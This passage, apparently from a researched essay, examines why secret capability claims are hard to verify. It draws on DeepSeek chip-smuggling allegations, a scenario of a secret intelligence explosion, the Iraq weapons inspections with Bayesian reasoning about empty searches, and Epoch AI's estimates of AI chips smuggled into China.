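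Officials sometimes say they know more. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military, had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around export controls (Taipei Times, 2025). The official would not say whether the attempts had succeeded, but did say that Chinese military procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify that claim.

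The claim about Blackwells, reported in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), was more specific. A senior Trump administration official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

The officials may well be right. In 1961 the best evidence on Soviet missiles was also secret, and it was good. But a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether it is based on a photograph or a rumour, or whether a second source confirms it. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic's *2028* cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. The Reuters report relies on the unnamed official, although the news site The Information had already reported that DeepSeek smuggled chips.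 Someone who counted Anthropic, Reuters and the government as three independent sources would be counting some of the same evidence more than once.

### A secret intelligence explosion

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay written for an online forum, argues that a company might get through an intelligence explosion before the public noticed. During such an explosion, AI systems do most AI research and improve extremely fast as a result.

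According to this view, once a model can do AI research, its most valuable use is inside the company, so the company has less reason to sell it. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, so far fewer people would need to know about the project. The company could record everything the AI workers do, erase their memories, and use other AI systems to watch its human staff for leaks. It could pay for the project by selling weaker models. It would already have built most of the data centres, and a data centre running AI workers looks much like one serving customers from the outside.

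The essay considers several objections and concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. One objection is that employees would leak. The author answers that the public would dismiss a tweet about runaway progress as more hype, but commenters pointed out that a whistleblower could bring logs, internal papers or the model's own research. That seems a good reply if someone gets the material out in time, since the essay imagines that the whole process might take only a few months.

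Customers and investors are another obstacle to secrecy. Investors want to see growing revenue, and training may require feedback from many users. Selling weaker models would partly solve this problem, but someone might notice that the company had far more chips than those models needed. They would have to know how much compute each model uses, however, and a company with secretly efficient models could serve its customers with a small share of its chips. A state could pay for the project without customers, but then more officials would have to know about it.

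Foreign spies are harder to keep out than the public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. If that is true, the Chinese government might learn of an intelligence explosion in California before American voters did. A rival's spy agency could then check a capability claim that the American public could not, even though the public's taxes pay for the response.

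### Reasons to hide strength and to exaggerate it

A developer that is ahead may keep quiet to avoid spurring on its competitors, attracting thieves or alarming its own government. A Chinese company that disclosed having certain chips could also be admitting that it got around American export controls. Patel and colleagues think that the original R1 paper omitted the compute used because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its public image suggested. Yet DeepSeek also had reason to appear well supplied to the engineers it hoped to hire, and Patel and colleagues note that its job advertisements boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use.

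A weaker party may exaggerate to deter an attack, as Saddam Hussein did by leaving doubt about weapons he no longer had. Companies more often exaggerate to impress investors or recruits. People also exaggerate the strength of their rivals. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used this to argue for billions in government funding. An intelligence official who looked into the claim later called it a sales pitch, according to AI Productivity's *Altman's 2017 'China AGI Manhattan Project' Claim Was a Funding Pitch*, which relays other outlets' reporting. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote goals ranging from military partnerships to lighter regulation.

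Understating a rival's capabilities, or what it would take to stop the rival, can be just as useful as overstating them. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call export controls futile in order to influence American policy. Anthropic wants those controls tightened, so it has a reason to say they work.

Almost any statement about who is ahead would benefit somebody, so a speaker's motive does not show whether the statement overstates or understates the lead. Singh's further claim that nobody outside the AI developers can measure who is winning is too strong for released models. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but anyone who doubts its score for V4 can download the model and test it themselves.

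### Are capabilities still easier to check than intentions?

Defenders of the usual view can reply that a hidden chip is still a physical object. Someone with access to DeepSeek's buildings and purchase records could find out whether it had 10,000 H100s in January 2025. There may be no such fact about an attitude. A government may never have decided how much risk of catastrophe it would accept, or its members may disagree, and whatever they decide can change within a day, as it did for Kehm's German general. Even someone who read every document and interviewed every official might find no settled answer. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing to build AGI. They argue about whether investors are putting in serious money, which an accountant could in principle add up, and about whether policymakers are truly committed,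 which can't be measured that way.

This reply is right about what a search could settle, but most people who argue about a rival cannot carry one out. When evidence fails to appear, believers can say that the rival would hide it. The official who told Reuters about the Blackwells added that the government expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of having used American chips. If so, finding no such signs in the model would tell us very little, because we would expect to find none whether or not DeepSeek had used the chips. The case then rests on a judgement about DeepSeek's willingness to deceive, which is an intention claim. Belief in a secret Chinese AGI project likewise depends on whether China's leaders want AGI badly enough to build it in secret, which is roughly what Chan and the Jamestown Foundation disagree about. The American missile estimates of 1960 had the same weakness.

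How much secrecy prevents a capability claim from being checked depends on what the believer is willing to specify. The official named a type of chip and a region, so an inspector or a defector from the data centre could still prove the claim wrong. The earlier claim about "large volumes" of H100s included no number or place, so almost any later discovery would fit it. If a believer responds to each failed search by supposing that the chips are better hidden, the claim about chips is no easier to check than the politician's claim that the rival doesn't care about catastrophe.

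## Iraq's missing weapons: what an empty search shows

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, publicly arguing that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. United Nations inspectors had just spent nearly four months testing this capability claim, with the legal right to go anywhere in the country. They found almost nothing, but many governments still believed Iraq had the weapons. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them in 1991.

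### The nuclear programme that outsiders missed

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and let inspectors confirm that it had. Economic sanctions would stay until they did. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), who studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of officials on both sides, found that Iraq's weapons scientists advised admitting everything, because programmes with thousands of employees were too big to hide. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, overruled them and decided that Iraq would disclose only what it thought outsiders already knew. Its intelligence services had a few weeks to disguise the rest.

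The cover-up soon failed. A team under the inspector David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment useful only in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having one, then hinted that some scientists might have acted on their own, and finally admitted that the programme existed. It had been within a few years of producing a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had missed it, even though its inspections before the war were meant to assure other countries that Iraq had no such programme. American analysts had missed it too. Kenneth Pollack recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that when he was at the CIA, its technical experts thought Iraq was much further from a bomb.

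The agencies' first big mistake about Iraq was an underestimate, and they did not want to repeat it. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors more to keep its options open than to hide past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer considers this a sensible judgement at the time, but says nobody seriously revisited it. For the next 12 years, this judgement about Iraq's intentions influenced how agencies read the evidence about its capabilities.

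### From "unaccounted for" to "hidden"

At the time of the convoy, Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that the inspectors had not found. It secretly burned them, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground instead of handing them over. Iraq began to admit this in 1992, but by then nobody could measure exactly how much it had destroyed.

The inspectors' work came to resemble an audit:

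unaccounted for = produced or imported − used − verifiably destroyed

One of the largest gaps concerned chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. In 1998 an inspector found a document in a safe at air force headquarters that gave the number as 13,000. Iraqi officials took it from her, though Iraq later handed it over. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix (2003), who led UNMOVIC, the UN commission then responsible for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, said in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that the commission had to treat that amount as unaccounted for. But nobody had seen those bombs. The figure came from comparing two Iraqi records of a war that had ended 14 years earlier, and an error in either record would change it.

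The anthrax figure required more assumptions. Iraq said that it had made 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in 1991. Its declaration of December 2002 left out 650 kilograms of imported medium for growing bacteria, and Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages. He said the medium would be enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, but this estimate did not show how much Iraq had actually made from it or still had in 2003.

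Even digging up the remains of destroyed weapons could not show whether Iraq had kept others. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 bombs designed for biological agents, and excavations accounted for 128 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). If the inspectors had found all 157, they would still have had to establish how many Iraq had built.

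Blix repeatedly warned against reading too much into the gaps. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, he said of the 1,000 tonnes that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he didn't rule it out. President George W. Bush presented similar gaps very differently in his State of the Union address on January 28. He listed materials for making anthrax, nerve agents and other weapons, and said Saddam Hussein had not accounted for them and had given no evidence of destroying them. A listener could easily mistake these gaps in the records for actual weapons.

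Under the UN resolutions, Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed, and Blix agreed that it was not the inspectors' job to find that proof. A missing record therefore showed that Iraq had not met its obligations, but it was much weaker evidence that Iraq still had the weapons.

### The estimate of October 2002

The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. According to UNIDIR's *After Non-Detection, What?* (2003), nobody who knew the Iraqi programmes seriously doubted that Saddam would rebuild them.

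In October 2002 the American agencies judged, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They admitted, as quoted in The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*, that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes. Yet they expressed high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of them. A search that found nothing could not easily weaken that belief, because the agencies already expected to miss parts of the programmes.

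The estimate cited Iraq's attempts to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, thought they probably were not. The leading alternative was conventional artillery rockets. The estimate also relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who described biological weapons laboratories mounted on trucks. German intelligence had questioned him, but the Americans had almost no direct access to him. Years later he admitted making the story up.

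### Nearly four months of inspections

Inspectors returned on November 27, 2002 and worked until March 17, 2003:

| Inspectors | Inspections | Sites | Sites nobody had inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC (chemical, biological, missiles) | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA (nuclear) | 237 | 148 | 27 |

The inspectors arrived without notice, and Iraq almost always let them in promptly, including at presidential sites and private homes. By mid-February they had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far agreed with Iraq's declarations. They used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried facilities. They also followed up reports of mobile weapons laboratories and saw mobile food-testing laboratories. They had asked to interview 54 scientists privately but managed only 14 such interviews.

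The inspectors did find some banned items, including 14 empty chemical warheads and a small amount of an ingredient for mustard gas. They also ruled that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, broke the 150-kilometre range limit. One had flown 183 kilometres in a test. Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision. Blix said that the first warheads found might have been overlooked since 1991, as Iraq claimed, or might be a small part of a larger hidden stock.

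Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was more optimistic about settling the nuclear question. On January 27 he said that if Iraq cooperated, his agency should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that the country had no nuclear weapons programme, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). He added that the agency could use intrusive inspections to assess whether a state had such a programme even without the state's full cooperation, according to UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (2003). The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* states that by March 7 he had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its programme. He also said the aluminium tubes appeared to be for rockets, and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

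The same day, Blix reported in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that Iraqi cooperation had sped up since the end of January and that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, not years. He would rather have had twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. The war began 12 days later. In his *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that June, Blix still thought that the failure to find weapons could mean either that Iraq had destroyed them or that it had hidden them well.

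The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with the access that military occupation gave it, then took over the search. David Kay, its first leader, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that autumn that Iraq had largely destroyed its weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles before the war. He still could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, but according to RFE/RL he told senators that he judged there were none.

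According to the British Iraq Inquiry, the Survey Group also found that Saddam had wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons. So the CIA was at least partly right in 1991 about what he wanted. But the agencies wrongly treated his wish for weapons as strong evidence that he had them. Braut-Hegghammer found that when scientists proposed new weapons programmes after the inspectors left, officials told them not to proceed because the programmes would violate UN resolutions.

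### How much an empty search should change a belief

How much an empty search should lower someone's belief depends on the detection rate, the probability that the search would find the weapons if they were there. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that the inspectors never report weapons that don't exist. Imagine 100 countries for which the evidence is equally strong, so that 80 have weapons and 20 don't. With a detection rate of 50%, inspectors find weapons in 40 countries and nothing in the other 60. Since 40 of those 60 countries have weapons, the person should now be about 67% sure.

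If the search finds real weapons nine times in ten, it misses only eight of the 80. That leaves 28 empty searches, and the probability falls to 8 ÷ 28, or 29%. If the weapons are impossible to find, all 100 searches are empty and the probability stays at 80%. In general, for an initial belief *p* and a detection rate *d*:

belief after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The initial belief matters a great deal too:

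| Detection rate | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 16% |

Someone who is already 95% sure can therefore accept that the search was very good and still think that the weapons probably exist.

Some people in Washington came close to assuming a detection rate of zero. The Washington Institute describes the American view that inspectors could usefully verify a complete Iraqi declaration but, without one, could not find what Iraq had hidden. Taken literally, this means that no number of empty inspections would be evidence that Iraq had no hidden weapons.

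A less extreme believer could be almost as hard to persuade. Suppose the person who is 80% sure thinks that, if the weapons exist, there is a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden them perfectly, and that otherwise a search would find them nine times in ten. An empty search then lowers the belief in weapons only to 69%, and makes the person 91% sure that any weapons are perfectly hidden. A second search of the same quality lowers the belief to 67%, and further searches can never bring it below two thirds.

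The detection rate in Iraq was above zero and probably varied by weapon. A nuclear programme needs large plants and unusual equipment, and inspectors exposed Iraq's within months in 1991 despite the cover-up. They did not uncover the biological programme until 1995. So the inspections of 2002–03 should have greatly reduced belief in a revived nuclear programme, but reduced belief in a small stock of anthrax much less. The number of visits is a poor guide to the detection rate. Two independent searches, each with a 50% chance of success, have a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but hundreds of visits to the wrong places may all miss the same bunker.

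Searches based on intelligence tips were more informative. Blix reported that one tip led to a private home with documents about enriching uranium with lasers, while others led to sites with no banned items. If an informant names a building and inspectors find nothing there, either someone has moved the weapons or the informant was wrong. A failed tip therefore casts doubt on the informant's other claims. If those claims were among the reasons for starting at 80%, the 80% was too high.

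### Why Iraq could not clear itself

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq did not prove that it had no weapons, though it seemed to have every reason to. Each new admission proved that Iraq had lied before and so made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

In 1995, when inspectors had strong evidence of the biological programme, Iraq's leaders argued about whether to admit it. The senior minister Tariq Aziz wanted to confess. Hussein Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden biological weapons among its chemical ones in earlier declarations, so a confession would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted producing large quantities of biological agents but implausibly denied putting them into weapons. Soon afterwards Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq's leaders feared what he might reveal and handed over their hidden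 documents, which sceptics on the Security Council took as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

Iraq also had reason to doubt that honesty would end the sanctions. Resolution 687 did not lift them automatically, and in 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, indicated that they would stay whatever Iraq did. A study of the case, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, argues that the main obstacle to full openness was the difficulty of convincing Iraq that sanctions could ever end.

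By 2002 Iraq also had little convincing evidence that it had destroyed its weapons. It had done so in secret, partly through security services that it did not want to expose. Blix found it hard to believe that such a bureaucratic state had no more records. When Iraq gave him the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons, he reasoned that there must also be records of the quantities. He may have been right that more documents existed, but Saddam's government could not necessarily produce them. Braut-Hegghammer found that some officials ignored orders to cooperate even when ministers pleaded with them. Some hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Some senior officials didn't even believe Saddam when he said that there were no weapons.

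A common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons. UN inspectors suggested this to Washington and London as early as 1992, and the postwar investigation reached a similar conclusion. But Braut-Hegghammer notes that some of the same people made both judgements, so they are not entirely independent. Deliberate ambiguity also fits poorly with Iraq's behaviour in early 2003, when it denied having weapons and offered new ways to prove it. After his capture, Saddam admitted that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When his interrogators asked whether failing to disclose everything had also been a mistake, he said it was a very good question but didn't answer it.

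Even honest efforts to comply could look like deception. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer ordered another to remove mentions of "nerve agents". Powell took this as proof of concealment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study concluded that he had misread it. Iraqi officials wanted to remove any trace that inspectors might treat as a violation. The intercept was weak evidence either way, because an officer might give such an order whether he was hiding nerve gas or only feared being accused of it.

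### What the investigations blamed

In 2005 an American commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. Time's *No Holds Barred* quotes the commission as finding that most of the underlying information was "either worthless or misleading". The commission also found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof. They looked for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons, and explained away evidence against their view as Iraqi deception.

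The political scientist Robert Jervis was more forgiving of the central conclusion. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis thought the agencies' view of Saddam was wrong but "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". On this account, their real failure was being so certain. Jervis doubted that asking harder questions would have changed their analysis much. According to Braut-Hegghammer, he also criticised the agencies for not being curious about other reasons for Iraq's behaviour, such as embarrassment over its past.

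Jervis's defence works better for October 2002 than for March 2003. Before the inspectors returned, Iraq's record of lying and four years without access could justify a strong suspicion. By March, inspectors had visited hundreds of sites, followed up tips and found an innocent explanation for the tubes. This work might not have ended the suspicion, but it should have weakened it. Lord Butler's British review (2004) expressed surprise that neither officials nor the intelligence services re-evaluated their information as inspectors repeatedly failed to find the suspected weapons. John Chilcot's inquiry (2016) went further, finding that neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers had ever identified and examined the hypothesis that Iraq might have no such weapons or programmes.

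People still dispute whether politicians pressured the agencies. The Silberman–Robb commission found no such pressure on analysts, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. Butler found no deliberate distortion in the British assessments, though the government's public dossier had dropped important caveats. Chilcot cleared Tony Blair's office of improperly influencing the dossier, but found that the dossier expressed more certainty than the intelligence justified.

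A critic who debated Jervis in The New York Review of Books found this too generous. He argued that the size of the error, and the fact that it gave the White House the case for war it wanted, were evidence enough. He also disputed Jervis's claim that countries opposed to the war believed in the weapons, noting that Germany had made a special effort to warn the CIA about Curveball. George Tenet, the CIA's director, said he never received the warnings. Pollack, who had argued for an invasion before the war, thinks both sides are partly right. In his view, the agencies overestimated the programmes, and the administration then stretched their estimates to justify going to war at once.

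The CIA held the central belief under two earlier presidents, which suggests that pressure did not create it. Pressure better explains why governments presented the belief with such certainty, and perhaps why it was not reassessed in early 2003. By then, better evidence might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides historians into those who think Bush mainly wanted to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and those who think he mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, a clean report from the inspectors would have removed a justification for the war but not Bush's main reason for it.

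### How far the comparison with AI goes

The same audit works for chips. An analyst can add up the chips a country has made or imported and subtract those that outsiders have located. The rest are unaccounted for, like the chips missing at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Unaccounted-for chips might be in a secret data centre, but they might also be broken, resold or in a warehouse, or the sales figures might be wrong.

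A Chinese company accused of having 100,000 smuggled chips would also face the cheater's dilemma if it actually had 20,000. It could disprove the accusation by opening its records, but that would mean admitting to 20,000 violations of American export controls and exposing the people who sold it the chips. Iraq faced a similar problem in early 2002, when it considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American claims. It decided not to, partly because the declarations would have revealed its former suppliers.

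Models are harder to audit than bombs because anyone who has the files can copy them. DeepSeek's V3 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete a model and still not know whether another copy existed. But running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so counting chips would limit what someone could do with a secret copy.

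An empty search also goes out of date faster for AI. In Iraq, the main question was whether weapons from before 1991 still existed, and the answer stayed the same for 12 years, so Blix could reasonably ask for a few more months. A few months can be enough to train a new AI model. Suppose a thorough search lowers someone's belief that a rival has a secret project from 80% to 29%. If a rival without such a project has a 3% chance of starting one each month, that belief should rise back to about 50% after a year without another search.

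Iraq had to accept inspectors because it had just lost a war, but nobody has a comparable right to inspect Chinese or American data centres. Outsiders don't know how often satellite images, leaks and company documents would reveal a site that a government was trying to hide. If the detection rate were 46%, the share of known AI compute that Epoch AI has mapped, an empty search would lower the probability that a secret site exists only from 80% to 68%. The true rate for a secret site is probably lower, since companies had announced many of the mapped sites.

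## How many AI chips could be hidden

By the end of 2025, smugglers had moved AI chips totaling about 660,000 H100e into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That would be roughly a third of the AI compute in the country. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the low end, most of the smuggling has already led to an indictment or an investigation. At the high end, more than half of China's compute was smuggled in, and most of the smuggling left no public trace.

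Smuggling here means violating American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and were tightened a year later. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, so dealers there can look for customers fairly openly. In April 2025 the United States also restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 it allowed sales of the faster H200. The same type of chip can therefore be smuggled or legally imported, depending on when it arrived.

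### Counting chips as they leave the supply chain

Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity and combined them. The first uses alleged diversions of chips from legitimate sellers outside China. Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

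Two cases make up almost 90% of that compute. In one, an audit failed to find 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) at Megaspeed. In the other (141,000 H100e), prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2026), the men allegedly set up fake warehouses and used hair dryers to remove shipping labels. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

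The indictment claims that $510 million worth of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. It gives no figure for the rest, but alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered for the defendants went to China. Thailand's limited data centre capacity gives some support to this broader allegation. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres have a capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's formula for data centres, with an overhead factor of 1.74, gives a similar figure of 97 to 139 megawatts for 80,000 chips that draw 700 to 1,000 watts each.

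To get from the known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling has come to light. In simplified form, the calculation is:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that is real and reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for chip smuggling is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end). Nobody has measured this rate. The guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Epoch AI thinks chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

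| Assumed detection rate | All allegations taken at face value (282,000 H100e) | After rough discounts (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The discounts in the last column approximate those in Epoch AI's model. Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Using the midpoint of each range and leaving the smaller cases unchanged reduces the figure from 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which lowers it to 153,000.

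Epoch AI's own simulation repeatedly draws random values for all these inputs. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the last column of the table. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

Dividing by a fixed detection rate also means that each new case raises the estimate, even though an indictment doesn't change how many chips were smuggled. Without the Supermicro case, the allegations would come to 141,000 H100e, and dividing by 25% would give 564,000 instead of 1.1 million. Prosecutors may have exposed part of the smuggling that Epoch AI would already have assumed. If so, the detection rate should rise and the estimated total should stay the same.

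Grunewald relays a much bigger allegation, that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It comes from a report by The Information that relies on two people who know her. The alleged shipments contained more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Here too, it is unclear how far the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, or how many of them took place in 2026. If the overlap is small and most of the chips arrived by the end of 2025, the known cases would total nearly 400,000 chips, against Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggling. In that case, either the true total is well above that median or outsiders have now heard about most of the smuggling.

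### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from the Chinese grey market:

total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that passes through sellers

The evidence comes mostly from reporters who contacted dealers. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips, and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

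For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each moved between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, with buyers arranging the rest themselves. Values near the middle of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips, or 146,000 after dividing by 0.82. Multiplying the two lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two highest give 1.8 million. Epoch AI's range is narrower because the sellers are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Still, the interviews do little to narrow the estimate, and they may count some chips twice if one dealer sells to another and both describe the sale.

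The range for 2025 is wider because fewer reporters counted sellers that year. Epoch AI allows for larger dealers during the months of the H20 restriction, when over $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally, according to the Financial Times. One company reportedly sold about $400 million worth. For both years combined, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

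Epoch AI then averages the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. This produces the headline figure of 660,000. Averaging also narrows the range, because a low value in one simulation is often averaged with a higher one from the other. As a result, the combined lower end of 290,000 is above that of either method alone.

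That narrowing is fully justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear in both lists, and the chips in the Financial Times investigation may include some of the Supermicro servers. Epoch AI acknowledges this overlap but still considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e. That seems slightly too confident, because the diversion method alone allows for as few as 180,000.

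### Why the published estimates are similar

Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria used their figure as a starting point and projected the trade through 2025. Epoch AI compares these numbers with its own:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
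|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The totals for both years come from simulations, so they differ slightly from the sum of the yearly medians. Each estimate falls well within the other's uncertainty range, but the estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its grey market calculation on the CNAS method. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback. The list of diversion cases is the main new evidence.

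Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the earlier one in chips but 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, such as the B200. The Financial Times had found that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the grey market.

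### Trade records, loan filings and serial numbers

Other investigators have looked for individual chips in public records. For *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, had already used trade data to trace restricted chips through Vietnam and Malaysia.

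The chips in these records add up to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. C4ADS argues that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. That is probably right, because competent smugglers would leave the model number of a banned chip off customs forms. For the same reason, such records can show that smuggling happens but can't be used to measure its scale.

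In late 2026, reporters found larger groups of chips. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) carries an investigation by The New York Times, whose reporters read hundreds of pages of filings with China's central bank. The filings list servers that companies had pledged as loan collateral. They do not name Nvidia, but the reporters compared the serial numbers in them with records on the websites of Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. They identified nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells.

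At eight chips per server, a common design, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips, or 3,500 H100e. A borrower exaggerating its collateral would have trouble inventing serial numbers that match a manufacturer's records. It is less clear who owns the servers. Supermicro said it did not do business with the companies, which may be true, since servers often pass through several middlemen. Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. Some of the H200s may have been legal imports, though companies registered many of the filings before the US government allowed those sales.

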